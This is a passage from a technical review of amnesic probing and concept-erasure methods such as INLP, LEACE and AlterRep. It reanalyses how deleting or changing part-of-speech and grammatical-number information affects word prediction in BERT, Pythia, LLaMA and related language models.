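The results for phrase starts help separate the effect of retraining from that of the restored labels. Removing phrase-start information did almost no damage, and knowing whether a word starts a phrase helps little in identifying the word. Yet the control raised accuracy from 94.21 to 96.96 percent with the word visible, and from 56.89 to 60.97 percent with it hidden. Most of this gain of about three or four points probably comes from retraining. When the word is visible, the output layer may learn to rely on it more than it did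 after BERT's original training.

For coarse part of speech, retraining could therefore account for the whole surplus when the word is visible. When the word is hidden, much of the surplus must come from the labels, since a linear probe can recover only 84.40 percent of the tags from BERT's representations.

The original accuracy is therefore too low a target. A better one is the unedited model's accuracy with the same labels and retraining, which Elazar and colleagues report only for visible words. With the word hidden, restoring fine part-of-speech labels brought their accuracy to 59.51 percent, while Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reached 66.95 percent with fine-grained labels after mean projection. The lower figure looks like a full recovery only when compared with the original accuracy. Unless the two set-ups differ in some other way, the 2021 deletion destroyed information worth at least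 seven points of accuracy that the labels could not replace.

The control also distinguishes poorly between erasers. In the rerun with visible words, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP and by 7 with mean projection. After the labels were restored and the output layer was retrained, accuracy was 96.56 percent with INLP and 96.80 percent with mean projection. The difference is larger for dependency labels, at 87.06 percent with INLP and 96.75 percent with mean projection, so the control can still detect severe damage.

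Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report how much accuracy rises when they restore the labels, but this figure mostly measures retraining. They had to change the model's output stage to make room for the labels, and this change broke its predictions. After mean projection of coarse part of speech, the changed model's accuracy without the labels was 0.19 percent, compared with 86.87 percent in the main test. The control then raised it by 96.61 points. Twelve part-of-speech labels aren't enough to identify nearly every word in a text, so most of that rise must come from retraining the output layer on the edited representations.

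Neither paper reports an obvious further test, which is to retrain the output layer on the edited representations without giving it the labels. If accuracy recovered anyway, the original damage would have come largely from a mismatch between the edited representations and the frozen output layer rather than from missing part-of-speech information. If accuracy recovered only with the labels, there would be a much stronger case that the missing property caused the damage.

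When words are hidden, the experimenter could also restore the tags that a probe predicted from the unedited representations instead of the true tags. About 16 percent of the coarse tags would then be wrong, but the control would no longer give BERT any information about the hidden word that its unedited representation lacked.

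## What happened to the part-of-speech result under better erasers

Deleting part of speech with mean projection or LEACE instead of INLP still makes BERT worse at predicting words, but much less than in the 2021 results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the test on BERT's last layer with all three erasers, for coarse part of speech, fine part of speech and dependency labels. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. The last column shows the control for LEACE, where 12, 45 or 41 random directions are deleted.

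| Word and property | Intact | INLP, 2021 | INLP, rerun | Mean projection | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, coarse part of speech | 94.12 | 61.92 | 72.95 | 86.87 | 90.18 | 93.95 |
| Visible, fine part of speech | 94.12 | 12.31 | 14.60 | 65.39 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Visible, dependency label | 94.12 | 7.05 | 8.74 | 79.49 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Hidden, coarse part of speech | 56.98 | 33.28 | 33.29 | 48.56 | 50.44 | 56.74 |
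| Hidden, fine part of speech | 56.98 | 6.01 | 13.94 | 34.20 | 37.60 | 56.58 |
| Hidden, dependency label | 56.98 | 4.67 | 16.96 | 44.61 | 48.20 | 56.54 |

In every row, both newer erasers lower BERT's score more than random deletion does, and random deletion never lowers it by more than half a point. So one basic finding from 2021 still holds for all three properties. BERT's output layer depends more on the directions that carry the property than on the same number of random directions.

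### How much of the damage was INLP's own

With the word visible, removing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points in 2021, while removing it with LEACE lowers accuracy by 4. LEACE hides the property from linear probes about as well as INLP does. A new probe identified 25.87 percent of the coarse tags after LEACE and 33.91 percent after the rerun of INLP. Always guessing the most common tag would give 31.76 percent. Making part of speech unreadable to a linear probe therefore need not lower accuracy by more than about 4 points. The other 28 points of the 2021 loss came from whatever else INLP deleted. That may include some nonlinear information about part of speech, but INLP does not choose directions to remove on that basis.

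The same reasoning applies to the two newer methods, LEACE and mean projection. Both make the class means equal, so mean projection's extra drop of 2 to 7 points must come from how it moves the representations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues consider the two methods comparable and recommend trying mean projection first because it is quicker. That seems fine for finding out whether a property matters at all, but the LEACE figures are safer for estimating how much it matters.

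BERT's whole distribution over words also changes less. For coarse part of speech with the word visible, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 3.21 in 2021, but is 0.49 with mean projection and 0.19 with LEACE. If BERT originally gave a word a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.19 means that probability falls to 0.83.

After LEACE, BERT loses only 4 points on visible words, so the weakness of the random control matters. BERT also loses 4 points when 240 random directions are deleted, as in the control for INLP. LEACE changes the representations less than that, but much more than deleting 12 random directions does, so a control of the right size would leave a gap of perhaps 2 points. The evidence is better for hidden words, where BERT loses 6.5 points after LEACE and only 2.7 after 240 random directions are deleted.

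For fine part of speech, rerunning INLP did not reproduce the 2021 result. INLP needed 17 rounds instead of 13, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the starting weights. The matching control then deleted nearly every dimension and did more harm than INLP. But with LEACE, removing fine part of speech had the largest effect of the three properties, 23 points for visible words and 19 for hidden ones. The 2021 conclusion that BERT uses this information was therefore probably right.

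The effect may be large partly because some fine-grained tags nearly identify the word. For example, the standard English tag set reserves one tag for "to", so an eraser that hides the tag also hides much of what distinguishes "to" from other words.

The order of the properties has changed too. In 2021, removing dependency labels did the most damage, but INLP also deleted the most directions to remove them. Mean projection and LEACE delete nearly equal numbers of directions for dependency labels and fine part of speech, and with these methods, removing the fine tags damages BERT's performance two to three times as much as removing dependency labels. Dependency labels probably came first in 2021 because INLP deleted so many directions.

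Removing information in a different way gives yet another order of importance. *Probing via Prompting* describes an amnesic test on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The test discards the attention heads that a probe needs to predict a property. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between words. Discarding the heads for named entities did the most damage, raising the model's cross-entropy by 4.22. In the 2021 experiments on BERT, named entities mattered less than part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* acknowledges that discarding heads may also remove other information.

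After mean projection or LEACE, when the word was visible, a new probe for fine-grained part-of-speech or dependency labels still beat always guessing the most common label by about 3 points, compared with the one point allowed by the 2021 stopping rule. BERT's output layer may use these small traces. If it does, the table slightly understates the effect of complete linear erasure.

The figures come from single runs, and a few look odd. For dependency labels, deleting 41 random directions gave a divergence of 0.28 in the control for mean projection but 0.02 in the control for LEACE. Either random draws can vary a lot, or one of the figures is a mistake. The effects for fine part of speech are far too large for either problem to change the conclusions there.

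Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries. They argue that testing these properties would add little because INLP gave no clear results for them. This is reasonable for phrase boundaries, since removing them did not hurt BERT on visible words in 2021 and a gentler linear eraser is unlikely to do more harm. But the argument doesn't hold for named entities, because removing them lowered BERT's score by 11 points in 2021, compared with 1.4 points for random deletion. How much of that loss would remain with LEACE is unknown.

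### Which words BERT still loses

In 2021, the most persuasive evidence was that BERT, after losing part-of-speech information, also lost its ability to predict determiners, conjunctions and particles but mostly kept its ability to predict nouns and verbs. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated this breakdown with better erasers and found that accuracy still drops most for function words.

Their breakdown seems to rest on very few words, however. They report that BERT got 80 percent of conjunctions right before the deletion, and that it lost 80 percentage points with INLP and 60 with LEACE. Five conjunctions would give exactly these figures. Working back from the percentages in the same way for every category gives a sample of about 334 words, of which intact BERT got 191 right. That is 57 percent, so the words were almost certainly hidden, although the paper presents the breakdown with its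 results for visible words. The reconstructed counts are:

| Category | Words | Right, intact | Lost to INLP | Lost to mean projection | Lost to LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 117 | 63 | 19 | 6 | −1 |
| Verb | 52 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Punctuation | 47 | 35 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Determiner | 34 | 30 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| Adjective | 24 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Adposition | 23 | 13 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Adverb | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
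| Particle | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Numeral | 9 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conjunction | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative number means that BERT got more words right after the deletion. In total, BERT got 81 fewer words right after INLP, 34 fewer after mean projection and 27 fewer after LEACE. As shares of the sample, these totals are close to the overall losses for hidden words, which supports the reconstruction.

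With the newer erasers, determiners account for most of the loss. They make up a tenth of the sample but 23 of the 27 words lost to LEACE, net of gains in other categories. Conjunctions show the same pattern, but there are only five, and the two pronouns are too few to support any conclusion.

Particles lost 78 points in 2021, more than any other category, but BERT still gets all nine right after mean projection or LEACE. Nine is a small sample, but if the true loss were above 28 percent, BERT would get all nine right less than one time in twenty. Adpositions and punctuation, which each lost over 30 points in 2021, lose almost nothing with these erasers. So INLP probably caused most of the damage in these categories by deleting something other than the linearly readable part of speech.

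The result for determiners is harder to dismiss, because random deletion didn't affect them in 2021 and all three erasers strongly affected them. But it is ambiguous in the same way as the fine-tag result. "The" and "a" make up much of the category, so erasing the category also erases much of what identifies these two words.

### Which layer matters most

In a second rerun, *LEACE* erases part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, runs the remaining layers, and measures word accuracy and loss. The words are visible, and there are 18 possible tags. Erasing with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and reduced performance most at layer 11, whereas INLP reduced it most at layer 6. The paper concludes that part of speech has its causal effect mainly in layer 11. It also concludes that INLP's result is hard to attribute to erasing part of speech, because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions.

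It would be easy to infer that the better eraser corrected the 2021 result, but Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak at layer 11 for visible words, and they used INLP. The two sets of INLP experiments disagree with each other, and their designs differ in several ways:

| | 2021 experiments | 2023 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 12 | 18 |
| When INLP stops | Within one point of the majority guess | After 20 rounds |
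| Directions INLP deletes | 264 at the last layer | 360 |
| Random control | As many directions as INLP | 18 directions |
| Measure of damage | Loss beyond the control's | Total loss |
| Layer with the most damage from INLP | 11 | 6 |

The most likely cause is the control. The 2021 experiments subtracted the harm done by deleting random directions, but the 2023 rerun did not. Deleting 360 random directions removes nearly half of a representation's variance on average. A deletion of that size could produce a peak at layer 6 by itself if it does more harm in the middle of BERT, where six more layers have to process the result. Running INLP again with 360 random directions at each layer would settle the question.

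The stopping rule could also contribute. In the 2023 rerun, 20 rounds of INLP did not bring the probe's accuracy down to the majority rate. In 2021, with fewer tags, INLP needed 22 rounds at the last layer to come within a point of that rate. INLP may therefore have left more of the property behind at some layers than at others. The experiments may also differ in how they treated BERT's special start and end tokens, which the 2021 experiments left unedited and the description of the rerun doesn't mention.

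Erasing with LEACE also produces the peak found in 2021, so INLP's side effects probably didn't cause it. A lack of later layers to repair the damage can't fully explain the peak either, because the damage should then be greatest at layer 12, which has no layers after it. In 2021, INLP did 28 points more harm than random deletion at layer 12, but 41 points more at layer 11. An edit at layer 11 may do more harm because layer 12 then combines each word's representation with the edited representations of its neighbours. An edit after layer 12 affects only the word itself.

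Neither rerun tests the other half of the 2021 layer results, that part of speech matters most around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the word is hidden. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a design for such a test. It applies LEACE to BERT at each of the 12 layers and compares it with random erasure that removes the same amount of energy, rather than the same number of directions. It removes negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence implies another), and checks on five tasks whether each deletion affects what it should. The deletions pass 8 of 11 checks. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowers accuracy on an inference task from 59 to 45.7 percent, but averaged over the deep layers it slightly raises accuracy, so a result from one layer can't be generalized to the whole model.

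### Erasing part of speech at every layer

A deletion at one layer leaves the model free to rebuild the property later. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn:

1. Compute the representations that enter the first layer for a large sample of text.
2. Fit LEACE to these representations and their part-of-speech tags.
3. Apply the edit and run the layer on the result.
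4. Fit a new edit to the representations that enter the next layer, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes what later layers receive. Edits fitted separately to the intact model could fail to erase the property when applied together. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because its side effects at several layers would reduce the output to gibberish.

The experiment used LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and Pythia, a family from the research group EleutherAI. Both predict the next token from the text before it. The edits were fitted on about four million tokens and tested on about four million others. SpaCy, an automatic tagger, supplied the part-of-speech tags, so some will have been wrong.

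The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column gives the score of a model that ignores context and predicts each token according to how common it is.

| Model | Intact | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
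| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

A four-letter word and the space before it take up five bytes. LLaMA 7B gives such a word a probability of about 1 in 11 at 0.69 bits per byte, and about 1 in 400 at 1.73 bits per byte.

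*LEACE* calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser. SAL and LEACE hide the same property from the same linear probes, yet SAL raises LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, while LEACE raises it by 1.04. At least 1.51 bits of SAL's increase therefore weren't needed to hide part of speech. The paper concludes that an experimenter with only SAL would have overestimated the effect.

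An experimenter using only LEACE may also have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models do worse than a model that uses only word frequencies. Pythia 6.9B does worst, at 3.57 bits against 2.66. A model that had lost only part of speech would still predict common words more often than rare ones. Even a model that had lost every clue from the context could match the frequency model if it adapted its predictions. A frozen model can't adapt, so it can end up giving high probabilities to the wrong words.

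The LLaMA models stay well below the frequency score, so scrubbing has not ruined them in this way. But the score alone doesn't separate the increase caused by losing part-of-speech information from the increase caused by the same kind of confusion. LEACE makes the smallest possible edit at each layer, by its own measure, but the edits accumulate over dozens of layers. The random control's deletions also accumulate, but they remove very little variance.

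The increase also varies between models in a way that is hard to explain by how much they rely on part of speech. In LLaMA, it grows with model size, from 1.04 to 1.34 bits. In Pythia, it goes from 1.89 bits in the smallest model to 1.55, 2.93 and 2.58 in the larger ones. The increase for Pythia 6.9B is almost three times that for LLaMA 7B, a model of about the same size, but Pythia 6.9B probably doesn't rely on part of speech almost three times as much.

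One possible remedy is to let the model adapt. *LEACE* suggests scrubbing a concept during training to try to prevent the model from using it. This would also give a better estimate of how much the concept helps the model, since the model could learn to make the best use of the remaining information. But it might also learn to encode part of speech nonlinearly, as the paper warns, which would make the estimate too low.

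The paper also calls for tests of narrower concepts and for checks that scrubbing changes behaviour in the expected way. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) provides one such check. It scrubs syntactic information from networks that translate sentences or convert them into logical form, then tests whether the representations can still be used to translate single content words from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax. Performance fell only slightly, so scrubbing doesn't inevitably destroy unrelated information, at least in those networks. A comparable check on Pythia would help explain its collapse.

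### Controls in tests on newer models

Researchers now use these erasers on many other models and properties, but some of their tests omit the step that makes amnesic probing informative, which is measuring how the erasure changes the model's predictions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies RLACE to five language models to remove information about whether an answer is correct. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the detection score falls from 0.941 to 0.479, where 0.5 is chance. After 32 rounds of INLP, it is still 0.73. The paper takes the RLACE result to mean that the deleted subspace is necessary for detecting correctness, but this concerns only what a classifier can detect.

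*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the original subject by removing the average representation of sentences that share the same sequence of parts of speech. A probe then identifies the sequence much less accurately, while removing averages assigned at random has little effect. But this test also measures probe performance rather than word prediction. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares LEACE and INLP with random deletions of equal rank. It states that it shows only reduced linear accessibility and that its models generated no responses after the erasure.

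Tests that do measure behaviour can have the same problem as the test on Pythia. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether two models that take speech as input, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, rely internally on a text version of that speech. Erasing text information with LEACE reduced their accuracy to between 0 and 0.3 percent on every task. For Ultravox, randomly deleting the same number of dimensions lowered accuracy by 4 points on sorting news stories by topic and 1.5 points on judging whether film reviews were positive.

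The control rules out that any deletion of this rank would have done the damage. But a model that had lost the text and guessed between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers. They may well depend on text information, but the size of the fall is weak evidence of how much. On another task, recognising emotions in dialogue, random deletion also lowered performance, and the paper advises caution about that result.

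A small effect from LEACE can mislead as well. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies how the language model Qwen-7B represents which of two events causes the other. It uses 30 pairs of nearly identical prompts and measures how much the model's predictions differ within each pair. Deleting one learned direction at layer 27 reduced this difference by 96.3 percent. LEACE reduced it by only 21.6 percent, and deleting a random direction left it almost unchanged. A sham direction of the same rank reduced it by 31.7 percent, more than LEACE did. An experimenter who ran only LEACE might have concluded that the model hardly used the information.

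INLP itself can give clear results when it needs few directions. In the small networks that Jiang studied, deleting INLP's subspace removed 78 to 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9 percent. In another case, INLP needed 23 directions to bring a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4 percent (chance is 50), and the network did its task as well as before, so it didn't need the information in the form that INLP removed. In networks as wide as BERT, INLP reached chance within 100 directions in only 4 of 16 cases, which is consistent with the hundreds of directions it needed for part of speech.

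In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed individual features of a learned dictionary instead of directions. They traced which features in the language model Gemma-2-2B raise a probe's toxicity score and which determine the next token. Removing the features that matter only to the probe lowered the average score from 102.52 to 41.28 and never changed the next token. Removing those that matter only to the next token changed it every time and left the score at 101.82.

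They describe this as a double dissociation between representing a concept and producing the output. This is partly due to how they chose the features, since features selected because they matter only to the probe are unlikely to affect the output. Removing the features that matter to both is more informative. This lowered the toxicity score to 36.50 and changed the next token in 38 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for a probe that detects true statements. So the model's output depends on some of the features a probe uses, though these features may also carry other information.

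*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain their own behaviour, provides the most direct warning about controls. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting a direction associated with a cue had a substantial effect. The effect was larger than that of deleting random directions matched to the covariance of the data, though this comparison met the paper's standard in only one of three runs. But deleting a direction fitted to shuffled labels, with an edit of comparable size, reproduced most of the effect.

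A control that matches the geometry can therefore still be too weak, and neither rerun of the BERT experiments includes a shuffled-label control. Erasing fine part of speech probably has a large enough effect to exceed that of such a control, but the 4-point drop on visible words when coarse part of speech is erased from BERT might not exceed it.

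## The view that a property should be changed, not deleted

Even removing a property completely could give a misleading result. BERT's training included no vectors without a part of speech, so if BERT fails on such a vector, it may be because the vector is unfamiliar, not because BERT relies on part of speech. Some researchers therefore prefer to change the property, for example from singular to plural, and check whether the prediction changes to match.

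### Vectors that no sentence produces

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* using the sentence "The boy with the keys locks the door", in which BERT has to predict the hidden verb "locks". An experimenter who changes the subject from singular to plural is aiming for the vector that BERT would compute for "The boys with the keys", but deleting the subject's number has no such target, because English has no form of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural.

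The graph-paper example shows how a model can then fail without using the property. It had nouns at (2, 0) and (4, 2) and verbs at (0, 2) and (2, 4), with the rare word first in each pair. Suppose a later layer computes

(*x*₁ + *x*₂) × |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / 2

For all four words, *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ by 2, so the layer outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is 2 for rare words and 6 for common ones. Swapping a noun for an equally common verb doesn't change the output. But deleting part of speech moves every point to the diagonal, where *x*₁ = *x*₂. The output then becomes 0 for every word, even though the vectors still contain word frequency, the only property the layer used.

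BERT's output layer can fail in a similar way, even though each word's score is only a weighted sum. Suppose "line" scores 5 for a noun vector and −5 for a verb vector, "run" scores the reverse, and a third word always scores 1. Halfway between the two vectors, "line" and "run" both score 0, so the third word scores highest. A model that had lost only the part of speech should have favored "line" and "run" equally over the third word. The scrubbed Pythia models that fell below the word-frequency baseline may have had this problem.

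Changing a value also allows a more specific prediction. A confused model choosing between "lock" and "locks" will be right about half the time, but a model that uses the subject's number should choose the wrong form nearly every time after that number is reversed.

### AlterRep

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a method for changing a property, called AlterRep. INLP splits a vector into the part that survives the projection and one component for each deleted direction. Amnesic probing discards these components, while AlterRep keeps them and reverses any that lie on the wrong side of their classifier's boundary:

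**h**′ = **Ph** + α Σᵢ *s*ᵢ(**u**ᵢ · **h**)**u**ᵢ

Here **P** is INLP's projection and **u**ᵢ is the *i*th direction, scaled to length 1. The sign *s*ᵢ is 1 if the component along **u**ᵢ is already on the desired side and −1 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the edit. INLP's directions are at right angles to each other, so reversing one component doesn't affect the other classifiers' scores. All of INLP's classifiers therefore assign the edited vector to the desired class, provided their boundaries pass through the origin.

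With α = 1, the edit moves the common noun at (4, 2) to (2, 4), where the common verb is. With α = 4, the value used in the main experiments, it moves the noun to (−1, 7), four times as far from the boundary as any real verb. So an edit that changes a value can produce unfamiliar vectors too.

The experiments concerned relative clauses, such as "the officers love" in "The skater the officers love is happy". The hidden verb "is" stands outside the clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT uses the clause's boundary to choose the verb, moving the verb "inside" the clause should raise the probability of "are", which agrees with "officers".

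Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues found the directions by running eight rounds of INLP on pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The word "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence. All the verbs were in the past tense, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to encode agreement.

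The error was the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the total for "is" and "are". When the two nouns differed in number, the error averaged 8 percent before any edit. Moving the verb inside the clause raised it by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Moving the verb outside lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, but there was little room for improvement. On the sentences BERT had originally got wrong, moving the verb outside lowered the error by up to 16 points.

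General disruption to BERT's predictions could explain both changes, because it would push every error rate towards 50 percent, raising low rates and lowering high ones. Better evidence comes from sentences where the clause boundary should not matter, either because both nouns had the same number or because there was no relative clause. Disruption should have raised errors on these sentences too, but the edits generally made no significant difference, though errors rose at α = 8 and slightly at α = 6. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues suggest that such strong edits may take the vector too far from its normal range.

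Edits to ten random subspaces caused small changes that did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the boundary in a way that is partly shared across types. The predicted effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although a probe could detect the boundary with over 90 percent accuracy in every layer.

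### A task that needs the property

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) still deleted the property but changed the task. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". It can't do this reliably without information about the subject's number, so the only open question is which directions hold that information. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, nobody knew in advance how much part of speech should help BERT predict a word.

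Lasri and colleagues ran INLP separately on nouns and on hidden verbs at every layer. They then deleted number from either the subject or the hidden verb and let the remaining layers run. The falls in accuracy are in percentage points:

| Layer | Directions deleted from subject | Fall | Directions deleted from hidden verb | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
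| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point in these layers. The pattern suggests that the subject's number reaches the hidden verb's position by about layer 8, and that BERT then relies on it there rather than at the subject.

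The figures also partly address the worry about unfamiliar vectors. In layers 1 to 8, deleting up to 44 directions from the hidden verb's vector had almost no effect on accuracy. A deletion of this size therefore doesn't disrupt BERT by itself, at least while later layers can still get the number from elsewhere in the sentence. In layers 10 to 12, disruption could still explain part of the fall in accuracy, because it would also leave BERT guessing between "goes" and "go".

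As a further control, Lasri and colleagues swapped the two sets of directions. Deleting the verbs' number directions from the subject, or the nouns' number directions from the hidden verb, did little harm. This is a stricter test than deleting random directions, because INLP learned both sets from BERT's own vectors for the same property. They conclude that BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and the number of verbs. An experimenter who tested only one set in the wrong position would have concluded that BERT doesn't use number at all.

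### Measuring whether an edit worked

Canby and colleagues compared deletion with change directly, using BERT and a similar agreement task. The property to edit was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the hidden verb ("keys"). They trained separate "validation" probes for both properties on unedited vectors, from a sample in which the two numbers were unrelated. These probes then scored each edited vector on completeness and selectivity:

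- Completeness, for a change from singular to plural, is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". For a deletion, it is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the probability of "singular", so it is 1 if the probe is undecided and 0 if it is certain.
- Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the probe's output for the other noun, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. The deletion methods were INLP and RLACE. The methods for changing the number were AlterRep and three gradient-based attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack), which shift each of the vector's numbers by a small amount until a nonlinear probe outputs the other value. At BERT's last layer, each method's most reliable setting gave these scores:

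| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Change | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Change | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two deletion methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that deletion may not be an effective way to find out what a model uses. Davies and Khakzar (2024) warn in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that more powerful edits may also do more collateral damage, which fits the low selectivity of the gradient-based methods.

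The low completeness of deletion is hard to interpret. A score of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one grammatical number a probability of about 83 percent on average. The vectors may have kept information about the subject's number, or the probe may have been confidently wrong about vectors unlike any in its training. The score would be the same in both cases because it depends on the probe's confidence, not its accuracy. INLP guarantees only that a newly trained linear probe will fail, but these probes were not retrained and, in the main results, were not linear.

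Canby and colleagues favour the second explanation. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP but achieved perfect completeness, so they attribute INLP's result to the idea of a vector without a number rather than to the particular eraser. On that reading, their result supports the worry about unfamiliar vectors but does not show that INLP left number behind. They did not test mean projection or LEACE, whose smaller edits might have confused the probe less.

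AlterRep's clearest evidence that BERT uses the edited directions comes from the agreement task. Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.62 percent of the time. At most settings, AlterRep lowered this by close to 100 points, so BERT almost always chose the wrong form, which confusion can't explain. But at the last layer, the vector at the hidden verb's position mainly has to specify the verb, whose number always matches the subject's. The edit may therefore have reversed the verb form BERT was about to output, rather than its record of the subject's number.

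### What a property's directions must satisfy

Both deletion and change depend on having found the right directions. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give four conditions for this. They split each vector into a concept part, which lies along the property's directions, and the rest:

1. Erasure: the rest contains no information about the property.
2. Encapsulation: the concept part contains all the information about it.
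3. Stability: the rest keeps all the other information that helps to predict the next word.
4. Containment: the concept part holds no such other information.

Correlations make the first condition too strict for ordinary text. Suppose a language has only two verb forms, "goes" (70 percent) and "walk" (30 percent). Even after an experimenter deletes exactly the right direction for number, the rest of the vector still shows which verb it is, and therefore its number. All 0.88 bits of information about number remain, and removing them would also require deleting the difference between the two verbs.

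Guerner and colleagues avoid this by measuring information as if the two parts were independent. They combine the rest of one vector with concept parts from other, randomly chosen contexts. The model then also produces "walks" and "go", so the choice of verb no longer indicates grammatical number.

They applied the measure to directions found with LEACE, for the number of English verbs and the gender of French adjectives. A score of 1 is perfect, and scores above 1 are presumably estimation error:

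| Condition | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

For English number, deleting LEACE's single direction left other information almost intact. The direction held only about half of the information about number, but that was enough to control the output. Guerner and colleagues replaced the vector's component along this direction with the component from a real context that had the desired number, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. Both English models then preferred the matching verb form almost as often as the unedited models had preferred the correct one. The method failed in French, which they attribute to the smaller model and its more limited training data.

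This way of changing a value has an advantage over AlterRep with α = 4, because the inserted part always has a realistic size. But the two parts may still form a combination that no text would produce.

They also compared deletion with change on a benchmark where the true effect is known. It consists of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the quality of the food. Feeding both versions to a sentiment classifier shows how much that aspect really affects the output. An edit to the classifier's vectors should have the same effect. The table gives the error in the direction of the estimated effect when the classifier had to give one to five stars, where lower is better:

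| Classifier | INLP, deletion | INLP, change | LEACE, deletion | LEACE, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, changing the aspect gave a better estimate than deleting it, especially with LEACE. Neither worked for GPT-2. Estimates of the effect's size improved less consistently than estimates of its direction. The comparison supports changing over deleting for predicting what would happen if the text were different, though even the better estimates were far from the truth.

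### Keeping only the probe's directions

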